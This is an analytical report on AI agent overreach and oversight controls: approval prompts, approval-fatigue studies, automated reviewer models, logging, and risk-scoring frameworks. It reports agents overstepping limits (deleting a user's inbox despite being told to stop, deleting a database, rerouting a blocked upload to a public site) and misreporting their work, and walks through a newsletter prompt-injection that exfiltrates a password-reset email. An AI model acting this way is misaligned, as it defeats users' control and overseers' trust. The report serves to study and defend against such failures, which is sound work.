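Telling the model to ask first doesn't guarantee that the user will see a request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A part of the system outside the model has to block the action until the user answers.

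Many users switch approval prompts off. In Claude Code, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. Every report involves damage, so they can't be used to estimate how often switching off the prompts leads to it.

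Other users see a prompt they can't interpret. In 31 of the reports, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in products on the market show only a raw command on one line.

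Yan's experiment suggests that clearer wording doesn't solve the whole problem. She had 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people, who decided on each action separately, approved 40% of the unrequested actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

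In a second group, a model screened the actions first and passed all seven unrequested ones to users, who still approved 46% of them.

Some of these approvals were probably reasonable. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and someone who agrees to buy a $25 lounge pass may want one. But about a third of the first group also let it read private messages or permanently delete an old work timesheet. People may have been careless because nothing real was at stake. Still, the experiment shows that a user's approval is a weak way of keeping an agent to its task.

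### Attention over many requests

Most of the evidence on how carefully people review approval requests comes from programming agents, which ask for approval far more often than a mail assistant would. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%. Neither figure proves carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

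A better test is to plant a harmful request and see who notices. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

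This is the strongest published evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes". They were also working in a test environment, where losing a file would not have mattered to them, and people may be more careful with their own data. The result also suited Anthropic, which was about to make an automated check the default.

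Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The type most often approved this way, at 36%, was access to the internet, external services or connected tools, which opens an outbound channel.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, even after accounting for how often and how long they had used agents. But developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action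 without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that the changes gave them something concrete to check. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also notes that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users still supervise, but they step in when something looks wrong instead of answering approval prompts. That helps when a mistake unfolds slowly, but not when the agent sends a message within a second.

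### What a refusal costs

In the newsletter attack, the user loses nothing by refusing, because they still get the summary they asked for. But a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight can lose a night's work to one unanswered prompt, and so has a strong reason to approve actions in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of growing trust.

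A refusal may not be enough either, because agents usually look for another way to finish a task when someone denies a request. This lets the user refuse one step without stopping the work, but it also makes the refusal less effective. If the user blocks the forwarded email, a model that is still following the newsletter's instructions might try to put the same data in a web address. Anthropic describes a harmless case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. A refusal is therefore a real limit only if it blocks the effect, here the data leaving the company, whichever tool the agent tries next.

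### A second model in the user's place

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped relying on users to answer every approval prompt from their coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode in March, and OpenAI introduced a similar feature, Auto-review for Codex, in April. Auto mode became the default on most subscription plans in August. By 12 November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, although a configuration for regulated health data still started with manual approval.

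Both companies use a second model to check whether a proposed action should go ahead. Anthropic gives its checking model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which could make a bad action look justified, and the text the agent has read, which could carry injected instructions. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower one then rechecks whatever was flagged.

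Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, an isolated area with restricted file and network access, and sends only requests to leave it to an automatic reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review, the reviewer approved 713, and Codex stopped to ask a person about three.

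In Anthropic's study, the checking model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 that people had approved, and people stopped six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, so the tired reviewers would have added almost no protection.

But these results don't make the second model a firm limit. Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, but that attackers misled it during testing and it "should not be treated as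 a guarantee of security".

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but notes that it let through 11% of dangerous commands. Writing about the March version, Willison preferred a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules.

Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who does check every action. So the evidence favours the second model over the typical user, but there is little evidence about a careful user who sees a few important requests.

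### A feature that loses its confirmation step

Suppose the mail assistant used to show each draft and wait for the user to press "send". An update lets it send replies directly, with the same tools and mailbox access as before. In a second version of the update, another model checks each message before it goes out. OpenAI accurately describes that kind of change in Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". But a criterion based only on permissions would miss the change in both versions.

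| Test | Nobody confirms any more | A second model confirms |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's excessive agency | Risk has risen if sending mail is high-impact | Still excessive on a strict reading, because the remedy names a human |
| Google's principles | Risk has risen if sending counts as critical or irreversible | Same, because the principle asks for human confirmation |
| CoSAI's principles | Depends on the threshold the organisation has set | Easier to accept, since CoSAI encourages automated checks |
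| Willison's three-part test | No change: it failed before and still fails | No change |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Changes from permitted to not permitted | Depends on whether the check counts as reliable |

The second model could arguably supply the independent check that OWASP's definition of excessive autonomy calls for. But OWASP's remedy is human approval, and it doesn't want a language model to decide whether an action is allowed. Its mailbox example suggests that sending mail is high-impact, since the remedy there for excessive autonomy is to have the user press "send" on every message.

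The change in risk depends on whether the user used to read the drafts. A user who read every draft has lost a real defence, while one who pressed "send" without looking has lost little and may even be safer with a second model. A single verdict for all users is therefore a judgement about what the design allows, which is reasonable for a launch because the developer can't know who will read the drafts.

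### What a log can stop

If the assistant forwards the password-reset message without anyone confirming, a good log shows the call to the sending tool, the recipient's address and the newsletter the assistant had just read. The developer can use the log to detect the theft, trace it to the newsletter and warn other users who received it. The user can change the password, which prevents the account takeover if the attacker hasn't used the reset link yet, but doesn't prevent the disclosure.

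If the stolen message contained a medical result, the disclosure can't be undone. Díaz and colleagues write that the damage from data disclosure "is often irreversible", and logging the message when it is sent can't change that. OWASP's classification is therefore right for the theft itself.

Deletion is different because a user with a record and a backup can undo it. Anthropic relies on this kind of reversibility in Claude Code's auto mode. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check by the second model, since developers can review the edits through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. For reversible actions, a record and a way to undo them can provide much of the protection of approval while taking less of the user's attention.

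Logs can also feed a control that acts before harm is done. CoSAI calls for monitoring that detects unusual behaviour "at machine speed", and for procedures to isolate a rogue agent. In the newsletter attack, the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive messages before it sends anything. A monitor that noticed this search during a request for a summary could suspend the agent before it sent the messages. The protection would come from the power to suspend the agent, though, since a log alone would only record the theft. OWASP also recommends rate limits, which slow the agent down and give a monitor more time to notice.

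The log has to come from outside the agent. The Replit agent that deleted a database gave misleading answers afterward, and 41% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. CoSAI asks for immutable logs, which nobody can alter later. Someone also has to read the logs, but only 20% of the surveyed developers logged or audited their agents' actions, compared with 63% who required approval or warnings before risky ones.

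### Logs that only the developer can read

Díaz and colleagues require that an agent's actions be "observable and auditable" but don't specify who must be able to observe them. Recording everything on the developer's own servers satisfies their logging requirement but not the rest of the principle, including what the interface shows to users.

CoSAI's version fits a company that runs its own agents, since the company holds the logs and would suffer from the mistakes they reveal. It fits a consumer's mail assistant less well, because the developer would hold the only full record of its own product's failures.

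Anthropic used such logs from real Claude Code sessions to compare manual approval with auto mode. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to let it analyse their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Only a company with the logs could have made this comparison, and outsiders can't repeat it. Nor can they check, for example, whether people chose manual approval for more dangerous work, which could explain part of the gap.

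Publishing everyone's logs would expose their mail, but a developer could give each user a readable history of what the assistant did in their own account, including the messages it opened and the addresses it wrote to. An independent auditor could also examine a sample of logs from many accounts under a duty of confidentiality. Logs that only the developer can read help it repair its product, but they don't let users or outside judges verify what the assistant did, and that verification is much of the purpose of observability.

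### The form each can take in a criterion

Approval can count as a limit in a feature-risk criterion if the criterion defines what approval means. "A human is in the loop" is too weak, since it would cover the prompts that most of Anthropic's testers clicked through. A stricter version would accept an approval step only when:

- software outside the model holds the action until the user answers;
- it covers a short list of serious actions, fixed in advance, such as writing to a new recipient, deleting permanently or paying;
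- the prompt shows the effect, for an email the recipient and the full text;
- the user can't switch it off for everything with one click;
- a refusal also blocks other routes to the same result.

A customer could check the first four with a test account and a few emails to herself. The fourth doesn't have to mean more prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a study of 16 people, 13 of whom said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The paper's alternative tied each such choice to a boundary, such as a particular resource, so the same careless click granted much less access.

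The developer's data has to show whether users notice bad requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measures that a developer could publish, including how long people take to approve requests, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they spot planted ones. The planted requests are harmless but contain a material error, and the system blocks them whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers approve everything, the paper treats the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. A criterion could likewise ignore an approval step whose reviewers catch only one planted request in seven.

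Logging should play a more limited part in the criterion. A log shouldn't excuse a new power that can do irreversible damage, but the lack of a log should count against any feature that acts unattended. For reversible actions, the criterion could accept a history the user can read and a working undo in place of approval. An assistant that files newsletters overnight could then pass without asking for approval if the user can see and reverse each move the next morning, but it would still have to ask before writing to an address the user had never used.

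## Tools that turn the criteria into scores and checklists

A rule such as "ask before writing to a new address" works as a test only if two people who apply it to the same assistant reach the same verdict. Google's questionnaire could help, as could OWASP's scoring formula, maturity model and standard for controlling agents while they run. These tools are mainly for organisations checking their own agents, which limits what an outsider can do with them.

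### Google's seven questions

Google's Agent Risk Self Assessment asks security practitioners seven questions about an agent's safeguards. Even a truthful "yes" can leave a lot open:

| Question about the agent | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Does it have its own identity, with access only to what it needs? | Who decided what it needs |
| Does it keep a clear record of its actions, inputs and outputs? | Whether users can read all of the record |
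| Do people oversee actions on critical systems and sensitive data? | Whether they approve each action or only supervise |
| Does its model have built-in defences against prompt injection? | How often attacks get past them |
| Do policy guardrails prevent misuse of data and systems? | Which actions they block |
| Does it screen requests for attacks and clean its responses? | Whether an image link could still leak data |
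| Has the builder tested it against prompt injection? | Whether it passed |

The builder then receives a report that names two risks, rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. It sorts the safeguards into "mitigations that need consideration" and "mitigations in place" but gives no overall score or pass mark.

All seven questions concern safeguards. Google doesn't ask whether the agent reads strangers' mail, holds private data or can send messages. If a developer gave the email assistant a tool for sending messages without changing its safeguards, the answers could therefore stay the same.

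The builder answers every question in Google's questionnaire, and nobody checks the answers. The resulting report can be shared, so a customer could ask a vendor for a copy, but it would contain only the vendor's own claims. Google offers the questionnaire as a way to "start conversations and guide further research", advises users to consult a security professional and disclaims liability. The questionnaire seems useful for that purpose, but it can't show whether a new feature adds risk.

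### How AIVSS calculates a score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) produces a score from 0 to 10. The current version appears to be 0.8, which the security vendor Spektion (2026) listed in mid-2026. AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for rating the severity of software flaws. OWASP reasons that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can plan, use tools and remember, so AIVSS raises the score for those traits.

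The assessor gives each of ten traits 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. The calculation is then:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift adds part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. Unless the assessor can justify other values, the multiplier is 0.97 and the mitigation factor is 1.00.

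Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 or above are Critical. OWASP tells assessors to compare these bands and ignore small differences within them.

### The email assistant before and after it can send

AIVSS rates a vulnerability, not a feature, so a before-and-after comparison needs a flaw that both versions share. Here the flaw is that a malicious newsletter can give the assistant instructions. Before the update, the assistant only reads and summarises mail. Afterwards it also sends replies without asking. One reasonable set of factor scores would be:

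| Factor | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 1 | It now sends without approval |
| Tools | 0 | 0.5 | It had read-only access and can now also send |
| Natural language | 0.5 | 1 | Text now drives actions as well as summaries |
| Context | 0.5 | 0.5 | It relies on one mailbox |
| Non-determinism | 1 | 1 | The same input can produce different behaviour |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | Its logs are partial |
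| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
| Identity | 0 | 0 | It always acts as the same user |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | It can't change its own settings |
| **Sum** | **3.0** | **5.0** | |

The CVSS scores can come from OWASP's worked examples. OWASP gives 2.1 to an attack that makes an online assistant produce inaccurate results, which resemble a distorted summary. It gives 7.4 to an attack with the same ratings except that the loss of confidentiality and integrity is high instead of low. That score fits an attack that can use a newsletter to steal a password-reset message and send mail in the user's name.

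- Before: (10 − 2.1) × 0.30 × 0.97 = 2.3, and 2.1 + 2.3 = 4.4, which is Medium.
- After: (10 − 7.4) × 0.50 × 0.97 = 1.26, and 7.4 + 1.26 = 8.66, which rounds to 8.7 and is High.

Adding the sending tool moves the assistant up a band, as it should, but most of the increase comes from the CVSS score. If the CVSS score had stayed at 2.1, the higher factors would have given 5.9, which is Medium. None of the ten factors measures whether the agent can access private data, reads untrusted content or has an outbound channel, so the three parts of Willison's test affect the result mainly through the CVSS score. If the summary display can load remote images, an assessor who overlooks that will rate the possible data loss too low, and the tools factor won't correct this because the tools are still read-only.

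Requiring the user to press "send" returns the autonomy factor to 0 but lowers the score only from 8.7 to 8.4. If the assessor also counts this approval as a strong mitigation, the score drops to 5.6. The score therefore depends far more on the assessor's view of the safeguards than on the autonomy factor, and the evidence on careless approvals suggests that "strong" would often be too generous a rating.

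### Whether two assessors would agree

A second assessor could reasonably score the same assistant differently, giving tools a 1 because it can write to any address, opacity a 1 because customers can't see the logs, and context a 1 because a mailbox covers so much of a person's life. The factors would then total 6.5 and the score would be 9.0, which is Critical. A third assessor who kept the original factors but accepted the developer's safeguards as strong would get 5.8, which is Medium.

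In OWASP's own example with a CVSS score of 2.1, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal over several conversations. OWASP gives self-modification a 1 because the assistant "updates its own goal state". But under its rubric, only agents that can alter tools, control flow or code get a 1, while those that can change only their own prompts or configuration get 0.5. Someone applying the rubric literally might choose 0.5, which would lower the result from 7.1 (High) to 6.7 (Medium).

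Assessors can also disagree about the CVSS score. Lakera, an AI security company that supports AIVSS, says CVSS scores can vary with the analyst. OWASP wants assessors to count damage to every connected system that a compromised agent can reach. For the email assistant, that could include any account whose password-reset message the attacker steals, so a strict assessor might start with a score above 7.4.

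OWASP's standard report format can catch a missing factor or a value off the scale, but assessors may still choose different inputs. The AIVSS scoring guide and its appendices don't report a test in which several assessors score the same system. They do include a December 2025 survey that OWASP calls an "external validation signal", but it asked the project's own contributors to rank the ten core risks, so it was neither external nor a test of scoring.

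The average scores for the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP takes this as support for treating the risks as closely linked, but averages also bunch together when people disagree, because high and low rankings cancel out. OWASP says it ordered its list by expert-assessed severity. Cascading failures, where an error spreads from one agent to others, come third in that list, but the surveyed contributors ranked them towards the bottom.

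### Using AIVSS at a launch

OWASP expects anyone scoring an agent to know its architecture, memory, data flows and dependencies in detail, and to get help from its developers. A customer trying the product could score some factors herself, such as autonomy and persistence, but not opacity or the mitigation factor.

OWASP borrowed its severity bands from CVSS, and its ten examples suggest that the bands may not separate agents well. The examples' CVSS scores range from Low to Critical, but after the uplift seven are Critical and three are High. All ten assume weak or missing safeguards, and OWASP presumably chose serious scenarios, so ordinary agents might fall across more of the bands.

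Of the four instruments, AIVSS has the clearest rule for when to reassess. OWASP calls for a new assessment after any change that may alter the risk, such as a new agent, tool, model, memory store or outside integration. New attack methods and scheduled reviews also trigger one. OWASP doesn't name the loss of an approval step, but the general wording covers it.

OWASP also recommends that a committee classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before deployment, using both AIVSS scores and its own judgement. Riskier agents then get deeper review. OWASP doesn't say which scores lead to which class, and the review is internal to the company.

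### The maturity model of June 2026

In June 2026 OWASP published a model that compares the kinds of agents an organisation uses with how well it governs them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) lists six adoption tiers:

| Tier | What the organisation has |
|---|---|
| AT0 | AI tools that staff use without its knowledge or approval |
| AT1 | An assistant that a vendor fully controls |
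| AT2 | An AI platform connected to its own data, which can't run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | Agents that staff configure without writing code, and that act on real data |
| AT4 | Agents that write and run code |
| AT5 | Agents it built itself |

The magazine also lists four governance levels. At Level 0, the organisation doesn't recognise that agents carry risks of their own, and at Level 1 it runs pilot projects without defined limits. Level 2 adds formal policies, a named owner and human approval of high-impact decisions. At Level 3, the organisation monitors its agents continuously, can pause them and enforces its policies with software. The full model may go further, since the magazine says the adoption axis extends to multi-agent and federated systems, which these levels don't mention.

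Each combination of tier and level is green, yellow or red. Green means governance matches the deployment, yellow means security teams may not see everything, and red means governance falls short. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the report, warned organisations not to operate in the red combinations. This gives the model a clear threshold, which the self-assessment lacks.

The tiers give little information about individual features, though. If a company buys the email assistant from a vendor that controls it completely, the assistant is in AT1 whether it only summarises mail or also sends it. If the company built it, it's in AT5 either way. Adding the sending tool could make the company's governance inadequate, for example if nobody has set a policy on unattended messages, but the tier wouldn't change.

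The organisation also has to supply the answers, because an outsider can often guess the tier from the product but would need internal documents to establish the governance level. Even insiders have trouble with AT0, since an organisation can't rate tools it doesn't know its staff are using.

### The Agent Control Standard and the inventory

Companies could avoid some of these judgements by automatically recording what an agent contains and does. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is partly intended for this. In September 2026, OWASP announced that the standard's creators had donated it to OWASP's GenAI Security Project. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks, which are points where other software can step in, and how safety policies work through them. A company could write a rule once and enforce it across agents that run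 on different frameworks.

For the email assistant, a hook could let a separate program check the recipient before the sending tool runs. Google's policy engines work similarly, but ACS offers an interface that other companies could share.

The other important part is an agent bill of materials, an inventory of an agent's components. Pillar Security, a founding contributor to ACS, says the inventory tracks models, tools and memory stores as they change while the agent runs. Comparing the assistant's inventory from last week with today's would show a new sending tool without anyone reading the release notes.

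Much of this has yet to be put into practice. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, a copy of the launch press release, lists the inventory among the current workstreams. OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* shows a sample inventory for an agent that summarises finances, in an existing format for listing software components, but labels it "work in progress". OWASP's *AgBOM with SPDX*, about a similar format, includes a request for help with a specification still under development. Pillar Security says it is adopting ACS, which is some evidence of use, but the company has a stake in the standard.

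Even a finished inventory of models, tools and memory stores would miss some changes. It would stay the same if the assistant stopped asking the user before sending mail, and it would show that summaries can load remote images only if it also covered the app's display.

A tool can also change while keeping its name. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an outside service. It had fifteen clean versions before someone added a line of code that stole data. An inventory with version numbers would show that the package had changed, but not that it had become malicious.

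Some products release updates too often to be realistically re-assessed by hand. Help Net Security reports that seven of the 53 agent projects in an OWASP survey shipped updates at least daily, and the fastest averaged a release every eight hours. Under the strictest reading of CoSAI's advice, that project would need three reviews a day. An automatic comparison of releases could alert a reviewer only when a tool or permission changed.

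### What a score would need before it could require publication

Suppose a regulator wanted developers to publish safety documentation for any feature that scores High. Under the choices above, the summariser wouldn't qualify but the sending assistant would. A weather lookup that only fetches forecasts from one fixed service would probably stay at Medium too, so the threshold separates these cases sensibly. No single instrument meets all the demands on a feature-risk criterion, however:

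| Instrument | Who supplies the answers | Baseline | Threshold | Facts an outsider can check | Rule for re-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF self-assessment | The builder | None | None | Few | None |
| AIVSS 0.8 | An assessor, with the developers' help | An earlier score, if there is one | Severity bands for flaws | Some of the ten factors | Changes that may alter the risk, new attacks and scheduled reviews |
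| Maturity model | The organisation using the agents | The governance that suits the tier | Red cells | Often the tier, rarely the governance level | None for a new feature within a tier |
| ACS and inventory | Mostly the agent's own software | An earlier inventory | Whatever policies the organisation writes | None, unless the company publishes them | None, though the inventory can reveal changes |

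AIVSS is the closest to being usable, but the regulator would have to add several things, starting with a standard set of cases with agreed CVSS scores, so that developers couldn't choose a mild flaw to score. The set should include ordinary mistakes, such as an assistant emailing the wrong person, because CVSS describes what an attacker can do with a flaw and doesn't naturally cover them.

She would also have to leave mitigations out of the score that decides whether to publish. Strong safeguards multiply a flaw's score by 0.67, which lowers even the maximum of 10 to 6.7, so no feature with strong safeguards could reach High. A developer could claim strong safeguards, score Medium and never publish the evidence that would let others check the claim. OWASP also calls the 0.67 factor provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work, which is another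 reason not to base the decision on it.

Outsiders need a rule for scoring factors when they can't find the facts. The simplest is to give each unknown factor the highest value, much as OWASP assumes weak mitigations until the assessor shows otherwise. A developer who thought the score unfair could correct it by publishing the missing facts.

Crossing into High can't be the only trigger for updated documentation, because a system already rated High can become more dangerous without its rating changing. Willison's test has the same limitation. The regulator could require an update after changes such as a new tool or the loss of an approval step, whatever the new score.

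Before relying on any of this, she should test whether assessors agree. She could give the same twenty feature descriptions to several people inside and outside the companies and count how often they choose the same band. If they often disagreed about whether a feature was High, developers would have good grounds to challenge the rule, and the scoring instructions would need clearer examples.

A number may not be the best way to answer a yes-or-no question. OWASP's AIVSS team is also working on decision trees, based on the existing Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization method, to help organisations prioritise agent risks alongside AIVSS scores. A tree for deciding whether to publish an agent could include questions about whether strangers can write to it, whether it can reach private data, and what it can send, change or delete without approval. Assessors might still disagree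 about some answers, but they would at least see which ones.

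## Whether developers cite the criteria when they launch features

If developers already explained their launches using these criteria, a regulator who wanted documentation for risky features would have less to add. Google did something similar when it announced with SAIF 2.0 that it was rolling out capabilities to make its agents apply the three principles. Launch documents (the system cards, security posts, help pages and risk notices that developers publish with a feature) show how much of this reaches customers.

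### Three grades and a small sample

A launch document can get one of three grades:

- Named: the developer refers by name to a published framework or test for agent features, such as OWASP's excessive agency, SAIF, CoSAI's principles, Willison's three-part test or Meta's Rule of Two.
- Ideas only: the developer describes safeguards that the frameworks call for, such as narrow access, approval of serious actions or a record of what the agent did, but doesn't name a framework.
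- Neither: the developer names no framework and describes no such safeguard.

Citing a developer's own framework for dangerous model capabilities doesn't count as naming a framework here, because that kind of framework doesn't test what a feature connects to the model. A developer can easily get the middle grade by describing least privilege and sign-off without having read OWASP's list. Engineers may also work through every OWASP entry in an internal review and never mention it in public, so a low grade doesn't show that a company ignored the frameworks.

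The sample has four documents. Two are from OpenAI, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), a product announcement that introduced an agent called ChatGPT Work. The other two are from Google. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how the Chrome security team protects a browser agent. The last document is the trust notice that users see in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, as quoted by the AI security company Mindgard.

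| Document | Date | Grade | Words that bear on the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card for ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025 | Ideas only | "access to more tools simultaneously" |
| Security post for agentic Chrome (Parker) | 8 December 2025 | Ideas only | "agent security principles" |
| Launch post for ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | 9 July 2026 | Ideas only | "when it needs your approval before taking action" |
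| Trust notice in Antigravity (quoted by Mindgard) | Undated | Neither | "can result in data exfiltration or data loss" |

No document in the sample names a framework. But the sample covers only two companies, so it can't support a claim about the whole industry. It leaves out Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and auto mode, Microsoft's agent features in Windows and Copilot, and Meta's agents. At least some developers elsewhere know of the tests, since one who worked on Claude Code's auto mode has referred to Willison's by name.

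### OpenAI's ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can use a remote web browser, run code in a terminal and read sources such as Google Drive through connectors. It combines a research tool and a browsing agent that OpenAI had already released separately.

In the system card, OpenAI writes that prompt injection could do more harm in this launch than in earlier ones because the agent can use more tools at once. This before-and-after comparison is the closest anything in the sample comes to the kind of verdict a customer needs, and OpenAI cites no one in making it.

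An outsider could fill in much of OWASP's criterion from the card:

| OWASP's dimension | What OpenAI describes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The terminal can only download images and certain datasets; ChatGPT's memory is off | Whether the images can come from any address |
| Permissions | Users can connect outside sources and log the agent in to websites | How much access a connector receives |
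| Autonomy | The agent asks before purchases and emails; a "watch mode" applies on sensitive sites | Whether anything outside the model enforces the questions |

The open point about images matters because of leaks like the one from Salesforce's agent.

OpenAI also reports in the card that it trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world. The agent asked in 91.0% of the relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For critical actions, it asked in 100% of tests with payments and changes to document permissions, and in 99.9% of tests with high-stakes messages. OWASP's guidance on autonomy calls for approval that doesn't depend on the model, so on a strict reading, training the agent to ask fails the criterion however often it does so. Watch mode, by contrast, pauses the agent automatically if the user becomes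 inactive or leaves the conversation while the agent is logged in to something like a bank or an email account.

OpenAI says it may revisit watch mode, the terminal restrictions and the decision to switch memory off. A customer could treat a change to any of these as a reason to judge the risk again, but OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing anything when it makes one.

Prompt injection takes up a small part of the card. Most of it covers the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for tracking model capabilities that could lead to severe harm, and especially whether the agent could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI treated the launch as "High" in that area as a precaution, and the safeguards and outside tests that followed were far more extensive than those for the mailbox.

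### ChatGPT Work, a year later

ChatGPT Work can do more than its predecessor, but OpenAI's launch post contains less about the risks. According to the post, the agent acts across a user's apps and files, can work on a project for hours, and can run scheduled tasks while the user is away. In OpenAI's examples, it turns new Microsoft Teams and Slack messages into updated documents and shares important changes with the team, or updates a presentation when feedback arrives by email. It can also build websites and publish them at a public address.

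A reader could tell from the launch post alone that this product fails Willison's test. Incoming email is untrusted content, the connected files are private data, and shared updates and public sites are outbound channels. The post presents each of these as a benefit and never mentions prompt injection. OpenAI had mentioned prompt injection in April 2026, in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, which told business customers that built-in safeguards help agents keep to their instructions when they encounter injected text.

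The post still gets the middle grade. Users decide what the agent can access and when it needs approval. Administrators can restrict tools and sensitive actions, and can use an API to see conversations and actions at scale. A second model reviews important actions in connected tools before they happen, to help prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. These controls limit permissions and autonomy and provide observability. But the post doesn't give the default settings, so a customer can't tell which messages the agent would initially send without asking.

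OpenAI probably wouldn't explain its security design in a product announcement for a general audience, and some of the missing information is available elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, which covers the model behind ChatGPT Work, reports that in agentic coding tasks the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The launch post doesn't mention this, though anyone thinking of letting ChatGPT Work run overnight would want to know it.

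The post also went out of date quickly. On 30 August 2026 Willison wrote that OpenAI had been "furiously iterating" on ChatGPT Work since July, and called the product "extraordinarily confusing". Even a careful citation on launch day would by then have described a version that customers were no longer using.

OpenAI has meanwhile begun to label risky features itself. In February 2026 it announced an "Elevated Risk" label that, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*, warns users before actions such as opening external links or connecting to internal networks. The label gives OpenAI's assessment of a feature's risk, and users see it when they are about to switch something on. It came with Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) ties to his three-part test.

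### Google's agentic Chrome

Google should be the developer most likely to cite these frameworks. It wrote SAIF and the three principles, its employees know them, and it would look good if its products met them. If Google doesn't name them when it launches a feature, other companies are unlikely to.

Parker writes that the team "built on Gemini's existing protections and agent security principles", but he doesn't mention SAIF. Six months earlier, Chuvakin (2025) had called Google's three principles "fundamental agent security principles" in *How Google secures AI Agents*. Readers who don't know that article won't realise that Parker's phrase refers to a published text they could check the browser against.

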